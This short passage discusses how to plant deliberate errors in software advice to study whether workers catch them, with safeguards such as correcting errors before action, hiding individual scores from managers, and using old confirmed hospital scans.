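Planted errors need the most care, since a false label that slips through could flood a plant or hurt a patient. Staff should know that the software will insert some errors, but not which ones, and the software must correct each error before anyone acts on it. Managers should never see individual scores, because workers who fear for their jobs will check everything throughout the study. In a hospital, researchers could mix old scans, whose diagnoses later tests have confirmed, with new scans and attach false advice only to the old ones. A doctor who followed that advice would misdiagnose a patient whose treatment was already over.
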